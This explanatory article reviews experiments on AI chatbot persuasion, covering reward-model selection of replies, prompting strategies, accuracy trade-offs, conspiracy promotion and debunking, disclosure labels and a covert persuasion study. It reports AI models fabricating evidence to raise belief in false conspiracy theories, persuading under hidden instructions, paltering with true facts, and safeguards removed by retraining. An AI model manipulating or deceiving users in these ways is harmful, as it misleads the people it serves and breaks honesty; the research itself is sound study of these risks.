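One possible reason is that the training examples weren't especially good. How much someone's opinion changes depends on the person as well as the chatbot. A conversation with someone unusually easy to persuade, or someone who had answered carelessly the first time, could have made it into the training set regardless of what the chatbot wrote. The experiment can't confirm this, but it would explain why another method worked better with data from the same experiment.

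### Choosing the best of several replies

That method uses a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. To build it, Hackenburg and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the person's next message, to make it less likely to learn quirks of the training examples.

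In the later experiments, the reward model worked alongside the chatbot during live conversations:

1. The participant sends a message.
2. The chatbot writes 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment.
3. The reward model predicts how persuasive each reply will be, given the conversation so far.
4. The software sends the reply with the highest prediction and discards the others.

An invented example with three replies shows where the gain comes from. A chatbot is arguing for free bus travel with someone who rates the idea at 40 and has just written that they never take the bus. One possible reply appeals to fairness for people who can't afford a car, and the reward model predicts a final rating of 44. Another describes a nurse who depends on the night bus, with a prediction of 46. The third estimates how much time drivers would save if there were fewer cars on the road, with a prediction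 of 51, so the software sends that one. Without the reward model, the chatbot would have sent any of the three, for an average of

(44 + 46 + 51) ÷ 3 = 47

Choosing the best reply therefore adds 4 points if the predictions are right. With predictions of 46, 47 and 48, it would add only 1 point. A reward model is most useful when the chatbot's replies vary a lot in quality.

The researchers count this as post-training, but the chatbot's own parameters don't change. Only the reward model gets any extra training.

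The table shows how far each model moved people's opinions compared with the control group. The Llama and GPT-3.5 figures come from the second experiment and the others from the third.

| Model | Without reward model | With reward model | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | 3.04 | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | 2.12 | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 | −3% |
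| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.62 | 8.89 | 0.27 | 3% |
| Grok 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | 0.61 | 7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 | 1.27 | 12% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.76 | 12.74 | 0.98 | 8% |

Hackenburg and colleagues write that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive. This is a relative gain, and it matches the result for the small Llama model, where post-training added 3.04 to a baseline effect of 5.93.

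The reward model added an average of 2.3 points for the two Llama models and 0.6 for the commercial ones. GPT-4.5's gain may be partly luck, because the reward model added only 0.06 points to its effect in the second experiment. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

### Who could use a tuned model?

With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people's opinions by 8.6 points in the same experiment. Many models of this size can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even people with limited computing resources could build a highly persuasive chatbot and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

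Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. Every time the small model replied, this large commercial model had to score 12 candidate replies, which it had learned to do from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A government or a well-funded campaign could afford that, but someone with only a laptop could not, and OpenAI could withdraw access to the reward model. A small open model might be able to do the scoring, but these experiments didn't test one.

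*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained an even smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, by having it try to persuade another LLM and reinforcing whatever worked. The model became significantly more persuasive to AI listeners, though still less so than the leading models. This kind of training may be cheaper because it doesn't need a large commercial model or thousands of new conversations with people. But many LLMs concede to almost anyone who keeps arguing, so a model that learns to persuade them may not get any better at persuading people.

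Anyone who can use a good commercial model may not need to train one specially for persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o without a reward model was almost 3 points more persuasive than the small Llama model with one.

### Eight persuasion strategies

Changing a chatbot's instructions is much easier than training it. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions, most drawn from research on political persuasion, and assigned one at random to each conversation. The table compares their effects with that of a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

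| Strategy | Main instruction | Points above basic, all experiments | Points above basic, third experiment | Checkable claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts the person is unlikely to know | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely from the other strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
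| Social norms | Show that similar people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen before arguing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Chatbots given the information prompt moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those given the basic prompt. This is the paper's 27% gain from prompting, which is also a relative increase.

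Deep canvassing did worst, though it has worked in door-to-door campaigns. Someone who spends the first few turns of a nine-minute conversation describing their own views hears few arguments. The storytelling prompt asked for "authentic personal experiences" of people the chatbot had recently spoken to online, which an LLM would have to invent. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results apply to these strategies as LLMs carried them out, and that people might use them more effectively.

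### Why did personalisation add so little?

The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. They put the person's first rating and their reasons for it in the chatbot's prompt, trained chatbots on personalised conversations, or gave personal information to the reward model. The second and third methods also used details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. On average across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. No single method added more than 1 point.

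Chatbots without the personal information could still read and respond to everything the person wrote. The experiments therefore show that background information about a person adds little once a conversation is under way, but not that answering people's own objections is useless.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring. In two studies on controversial American issues, they tested whether an LLM was more persuasive when it customised its message, or when it interacted with people to make them think more actively about the subject. An influential theory holds that this active thinking, which psychologists call elaboration, produces stronger changes of opinion. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

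Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found that conversation was more persuasive than a written message. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the advantage of conversation was 3.6 points. Their experiments were larger, so they could detect differences that a smaller study would miss. Their conversations also ran for about seven turns, so part of the advantage may come from giving people more to read.

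After a month, however, the advantage had almost disappeared. The effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the message from 6.1 to 3.0.

Some other studies have found larger benefits from personalisation. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had personal data, although its lead over GPT-4 without the data could be due to chance. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology. They were also willing to donate more to politicians who used such messages. A one-SD increase in how liberal someone was was associated with about $2 more, out of $100, for a politician using liberal messages instead of conservative ones.

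Part of the difference comes from what these studies measured. Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message was and how much they would give, but a message can seem persuasive without changing the reader's opinion. They also compared liberal messages with conservative ones. A liberal reader may well prefer the liberal message, but that doesn't show whether tailoring beats a good message written for everyone, which is what a campaign needs to know.

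*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether tailoring political messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words that were tailored to the reader's real attributes, tailored to false ones, or not tailored at all. The false attributes serve as a check, because any benefit from tailoring should disappear when the details are wrong. According to a summary in *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), the targeted and untargeted messages were equally persuasive.

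Timm and colleagues also cite research by Tappin and others in which targeting people by a few demographics worked 70% better than sending everyone the single best message. The 70% is a relative gain, so it can be consistent with the 0.43 points. If the best message moved people by 1 point (an invented figure), targeting would add 0.7 points, which isn't far from the results of the larger experiments.

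Their own experiment had only 33 participants. A system that combined personal data with statistics it was allowed to make up moved people in its direction 51% of the time, compared with 32% for a text written by a person. (This 51% is unrelated to the gain from the reward model.) Because the system also debated with people, the experiment can't show how much personalisation contributed.

### Do more facts cause more persuasion?

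Hackenburg and colleagues think information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, explains much of why some chatbots were more persuasive than others. To measure this, they used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages.

Strategies that led models to make more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all combinations of model, training, strategy and personalisation, and 75% for commercial models. Participants' own ratings of how much they had learned gave similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on how GPT-4o counts claims.

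The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the information prompt caused both more claims and more persuasion. But that prompt also told the chatbot to correct misconceptions, use analogies and avoid emotional appeals, any of which could have made it more persuasive. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims, so its link with persuasion is a correlation.

Some results fit this explanation badly. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation and were 2.3 points more persuasive. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 points, roughly 15% of the gain. The reward model must have been selecting replies that were better in some other way, perhaps with more relevant claims. In the third experiment, by contrast, the information prompt added 17.5 claims but only 2.8 points. The social norms prompt produced almost three times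 as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive.

Grok 3 is another exception. The table compares conversations in the third experiment under the seven other prompts (before the arrow) with those under the information prompt (after it).

| Model | Effect in points | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
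| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok 3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

Grok made the most claims under both kinds of prompt, but was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. When all three models had the information prompt, people also felt they had learned less from Grok than from the other two. Persuasion seems to depend on the content of the claims as well as their number.

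A more direct way to test the effect of facts is to remove them, as Lin and colleagues did with their election bots, but it's difficult to remove only the facts. In *Just the Facts*, the paper on conspiracy beliefs, an instruction to avoid facts cut the number of claims per conversation from about 26 to 7, but it also made the AI write a third fewer words. The researchers added a group that talked to a concise AI, which wrote about half as many words but made only a third fewer claims. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of facts from that of length.

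*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words was in the contest with debaters and canvassers. The same relationship held among the human persuaders, so it doesn't seem to be unique to AI. The AI lost its lead when it had to write slowly and briefly, which is consistent with this relationship.

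This may apply only to opinions, because facts were the worst strategy for getting signatures in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Newer models may use more facts without any tuning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model with the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 experiments and 60 of their positions. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in 2025. The researchers think the newer model is the most likely reason for the difference, but the 2025 average includes some very small and weak models.

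### What happened to accuracy

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o checked the claims and rated each from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of them above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of the two fact-checkers.

The most persuasive settings were less accurate. Under the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell by 16 percentage points for the newer GPT-4o and by 28 for Grok. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 points less accurate than the older version, which was less persuasive. For the Llama models, the reward model reduced accuracy by 2.2 points. It was not trained to reward accuracy itself, so it would have chosen a false reply over a true one whenever it predicted the false one would persuade better.

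Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Among the ten open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. The smallest got 40% of its claims right, compared with 74% for the largest. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of using every method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of settings would be most persuasive, then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. To keep the test fair, they made each prediction without using that conversation's own result.

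Conversations with the most persuasive settings moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at first, the shifts were 26.1 and 15.2 points. With these settings, the chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

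### Were the false claims persuasive?

Chatbots might persuade people partly by making things up. Or they might make things up because they make so many claims that they run out of true ones that help their case. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation and offer two pieces of evidence, neither very strong.

One experiment compared copies of Llama 3.1 405B that were told to use fabricated information with copies that had the ordinary information prompt. The copies told to fabricate were 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Copies with the information prompt averaged about nine claims per conversation, so this is roughly one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations. Even if lies were very persuasive, such a small increase wouldn't have had much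 effect.

The other evidence compares settings that produced the same number of claims but different numbers of false ones. Settings with more false claims were never significantly more persuasive. In the third experiment, each true claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, and each false claim with a gain of only 0.01. Taken literally, this means that almost all the persuasion came from true claims. But the researchers didn't vary accuracy at random, and Grok, which made many false claims and persuaded people less than rival models, may account for much of the result.

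The contest with human persuaders suggests the opposite. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If false claims had no effect, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. The researchers conclude that claims persuade people whether or not they are accurate. But the study compared only 13 groups of persuaders, so the gap between 89% and 75% may not mean much.

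## Can AI argue people into false beliefs, and what prevents it?

When Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot, the chatbot could raise their belief in the theory about as much as it could lower it. Truth had an advantage on some other measures, such as what people were willing to post online. Several safeguards reduce the harm, but whoever runs the chatbot can switch off most of them.

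### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

This research began with attempts to correct false beliefs. Many psychologists thought that conspiracy theories satisfy a need for certainty or control, so evidence would have little effect on believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that believers had never heard a good answer to their own evidence. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut those reasons over three rounds of conversation lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to it about a neutral topic.

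In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 0-to-100 scale. After the debunking conversation, 27% of people rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Even among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their worldview, belief fell by about 6 points. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, belief had not detectably recovered. Most political shifts in other experiments faded much faster.

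These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20% of its starting level, and the effect remained two months later. The result also has some independent support. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the original backfire study, reproduced it with his students in two experiments at Dartmouth College.

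Most of the other replications involve members of the original team. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud and found that conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to much older beliefs.

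The effect was smaller when there were few facts to work with. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In each, conspiracy belief fell by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else. The public knew almost nothing about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about that shooting the model relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and advising caution.

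The evidence is mixed on whether the benefits carried over to later events. Two months after the first experiment, people who had taken part in the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

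### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method to test whether AI can also promote conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

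The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards left after extra training. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. In the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The sizes of the rise and fall were not significantly different in either experiment. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, after a conversation in which ordinary GPT-4o made up supporting evidence.

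The fourth experiment tested four newer models. The table shows what happened when their instructions were to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3 when they argued against the theory. These shifts are mostly larger than GPT-4o's, perhaps because the newer models wrote about twice as many words. Of the three models that cooperated, Claude raised belief the most and made the smallest share of false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a persuader can apparently spread a false belief without lying constantly.

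Across all four experiments, political views didn't reliably predict how much people changed their beliefs. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less.

### Does truth give a persuader an advantage?

Costello and colleagues found that the truth had no consistent advantage in changing average belief. With ordinary GPT-4o, debunking was 1 point more effective than promoting, and the margin of error makes an advantage of more than about 3.6 points unlikely. They think this is because people can't check claims during a conversation, so invented evidence can work as well as real evidence.

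*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that truth helps mainly when people already feel sure of an answer. Its models were more persuasive with true answers in the first trials, which used questions that people had answered very confidently. In the last trial of the first experiment, which used a question the person had been much less sure about, models persuaded people 82% of the time with false answers and 76% with true ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments were all unsure at the start, so they may have been less able to notice a false claim. Convinced sceptics might be harder to mislead, but those experiments didn't include any.

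Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot debunked their theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. Promotion seems to have persuaded many people that there might be something in the theory, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to more or less abandon it. These two patterns can produce the same average change.

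Part of that gap may come from the scale. The average starting belief was 55, so people had more room to move down than up. Anyone who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points, and anyone who started below 40 couldn't fall by 40. The published effect sizes imply that starting beliefs had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about nine in ten people had room for a 40-point fall, but only about seven in ten had room for a 40-point rise. Among people with enough room, roughly 18% would then have fallen that far and 10% would have risen that far, so the scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

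Debunking had its clearest advantage over promotion in what people said they would post online. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After debunking, the proportion willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to publish one against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, the proportion willing to publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, just short of statistical significance. Gemini had no clear effect.

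Costello and colleagues calculate that debunking affected posts 28 times as much as promotion did. But this figure includes GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories it was told to promote. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking had about three times the effect of promotion.

The belief ratings and the posts probably differ because friends and strangers can judge a post about a faked moon landing, while a rating of 65 stays private. Someone may therefore become more suspicious without being ready to defend the suspicion in public. The difference also makes it less likely that participants changed their ratings just to please the researchers, since they would presumably have changed their posts too.

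People's opinions of the chatbot favoured the false side. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a chatbot promoted a theory, and by 0.37 after it debunked one. People also thought the promoting chatbot had stronger arguments and told them more that was new. It was affirming something they already half believed, and a secret plot may simply be more surprising than its absence. (One result in the paper, which pools all four experiments, has the debunking chatbot ahead on these ratings. It contradicts the abstract and may be a misprint.)

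Users' approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot is misleading them. A company that trained its chatbot on their ratings could end up rewarding misleading conversations.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers tested a simple safeguard. They no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Promotion then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. The share of false claims in the promoting conversations fell from 23% to 6%.

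The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the promoting conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. If *E* is the average effect in the remaining 85.2%, then

0.852 × *E* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

which gives an *E* of about 7.8 points. Of the total drop from 11.9 to 4.6, about 4 points therefore came from weaker arguments and about 3 from the model's failure to promote the theory. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the second cause, but by this rough calculation the weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

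Even accurate claims can mislead. A chatbot could truthfully say that the American government once concealed a medical study from its subjects, and leave the user to infer that the government must also be hiding something about aircraft trails. Psychologists call this paltering, and a fact-checker who examined the claims one at a time would find little to correct. When chatbots argued for false beliefs, belief still rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 in the third.

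Costello and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the second or third experiment, and participants in the third were about eleven years younger on average. Age is unlikely to explain the whole result, because debunking worked about as well in both. A bigger problem is that the operator (the company or person running the chatbot) writes the system prompt, so an operator who wants to mislead people can leave the instruction out. The tests by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an operator who only wants the chatbot to be persuasive may also make it less accurate without meaning to.

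### Models that refuse

A refusal built into the model is harder for an operator to avoid. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models. Of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% and explicitly refused in another 15.6%.

Most models don't behave like this. Ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory 97% of the time, about as often as the version without safeguards. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested ten models, and only four refused to argue for certain conspiracy theories: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

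Newer models don't reliably refuse either. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 requests and Claude Opus 5 refused 3. The other eight, including GPT-5.5, never refused. The count includes only explicit refusals, so it could miss cases where a model wrote a post against the claim, which is closer to what GPT-5.2 usually did. Writing one post also differs from arguing with a person who might believe what the model says.

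Refusals also depend on nobody retraining the model. *It's the Thought that Counts* found that refusals on clearly harmful topics almost disappeared in a model without its safeguards. Anyone with enough skill can retrain an open model, and its developer can't stop them.

### Correcting the belief afterwards

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues told everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot that it might have lied to them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%.

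In the fourth experiment, the researchers also gave a correction to people whose theory had been debunked. The debunking effect persisted, so people weren't just agreeing with whichever chatbot they had talked to last.

These were ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, and the correcting model had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions. Someone misled in a private chat may never find out, and a fact-checker can't see what the chatbot wrote. The researchers corrected everyone, so the experiments couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted otherwise.

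An operator can't easily block a correction from somebody else, an advantage over the other safeguards, but the person needs a reason to look for one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether people would notice by themselves that a model was consistently wrong over five conversations with it. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

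Even with feedback, when a model was wrong, people were about as likely to think it had made mistakes as to think it had been instructed to mislead them. People rarely get such quick, clear feedback on political and historical questions.

### Labels and disclosure

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does very little by itself to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between messages labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled.

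*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that labeling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive in live conversations. 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to a chatbot.

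A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points, and people argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot. Seeing the instructions therefore made the chatbot less persuasive, but the experiment can't show whether this was because people learned its aim or because they learned it had been told to hide it.

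The experiment concerned policy opinions, so it doesn't show that the same disclosure would protect people from false beliefs. Disclosure might also make people resist an honest chatbot. For example, a health service might persuade fewer parents to vaccinate their children if it disclosed that aim. The accuracy instruction, by contrast, made the AI less effective at promoting false beliefs but almost as effective at debunking them.

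General warnings seem weaker than specific ones. Many participants in the trust experiments followed models that were always wrong, even though they had read that their advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the information made them more sceptical.

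Mislabeling an AI might also make it more persuasive. In Goel's experiment on false political beliefs, described by Tech Policy Press, GPT-4o changed people's beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human expert. Telling them it was ChatGPT did not have this effect.

European law now forbids some of this pretence. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. A similar label made no difference in the UK experiment. A separate EU regulation requires political adverts to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain how. It doesn't cover chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* proposes it as a model for rules that would make operators disclose a chatbot's purpose. Such a rule would need audits, because operators could lie about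 the purpose.

The duty to identify an AI may still be useful where people would otherwise take it for a person. Readers in the covert Reddit experiment, for instance, saw no label identifying the comments as AI-written.

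## Does AI persuasion work outside paid studies?

Most of the people in these experiments were paid to discuss whatever the researchers chose. Outside a study, somebody has to start the conversation, and most people use chatbots for other things. In the best test so far, eight weeks of arguments slipped into ordinary chats moved opinions about a tenth as far as one open conversation. Political campaigns that use chatbots to text voters seem to get roughly one conversation for every hundred people they contact. The effects outside paid studies are therefore probably small, though they could still decide a close election.

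### A chatbot with a hidden side

In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny worries that a chatbot could answer a question about dinner by mentioning that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. Grok did something similar, but more crudely, in May 2025, when it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether subtler persuasion would work.

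They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, with payment for weekly tasks such as planning a trip. People who already used another AI could bring their preferences with them. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026:

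- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing opinion on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

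Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because few Americans hold firm opinions about it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The chatbot had to wait for such a conversation, then add one or two sentences supporting its side, no more than once per conversation. This was still a paid study, since participants earned $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, but nobody in the covert group was paid to talk about UBI.

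The researchers expected nearly everyone in that group to come across the topic. After five weeks, only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, UBI had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the covert group. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

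The chatbot would have had even fewer chances with other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service and everyday money and work in 4.5%, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

### How far opinions moved

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% intervals where the paper gives them. A positive number means opinions moved towards the side the chatbot argued for.

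| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions about UBI, combined | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Yes-or-no support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

For the last row, Velez and colleagues imagined a referendum on the payment. They counted supporters as voting yes and everyone else, including neutral people, as voting no. Someone who moved one step, from neutral to mild support, therefore counts as having changed their vote.

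The covert effect of 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it includes everyone the researchers assigned to the covert chatbot, even the 40% who never came across UBI. Leaving those people out would spoil the random comparison, because people who talk to a chatbot about unemployment may differ from people who don't, and their opinions about UBI might have changed anyway. A company thinking about changing its chatbot's instructions would also want this estimate, since the company couldn't choose what its users talked about either.

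To estimate the effect on people who did receive an argument, the researchers divided by the share of people the instruction had reached. Among those who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of having had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The paper gives 0.068, calculated from unrounded figures. This assumes that the hidden instruction could change opinions only through those conversations, which seems reasonable. The result is still less than a fifth of the overt effect. The rarity of the conversations therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap and leaves a factor of about five unexplained.

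The covert arguments were certainly shorter. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the overt one. Having more of these conversations didn't seem to change people's opinions more. The researchers used each person's earlier chats to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the lowest third had 0.78, but their opinions moved by similar amounts.

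The covert effect is barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for movement in one direction. It could be zero, or about twice the published estimate. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing over time.

### Was the chatbot just bad at persuading?

Velez and colleagues ran two other experiments to check whether a weak prompt or a weak model could explain the result.

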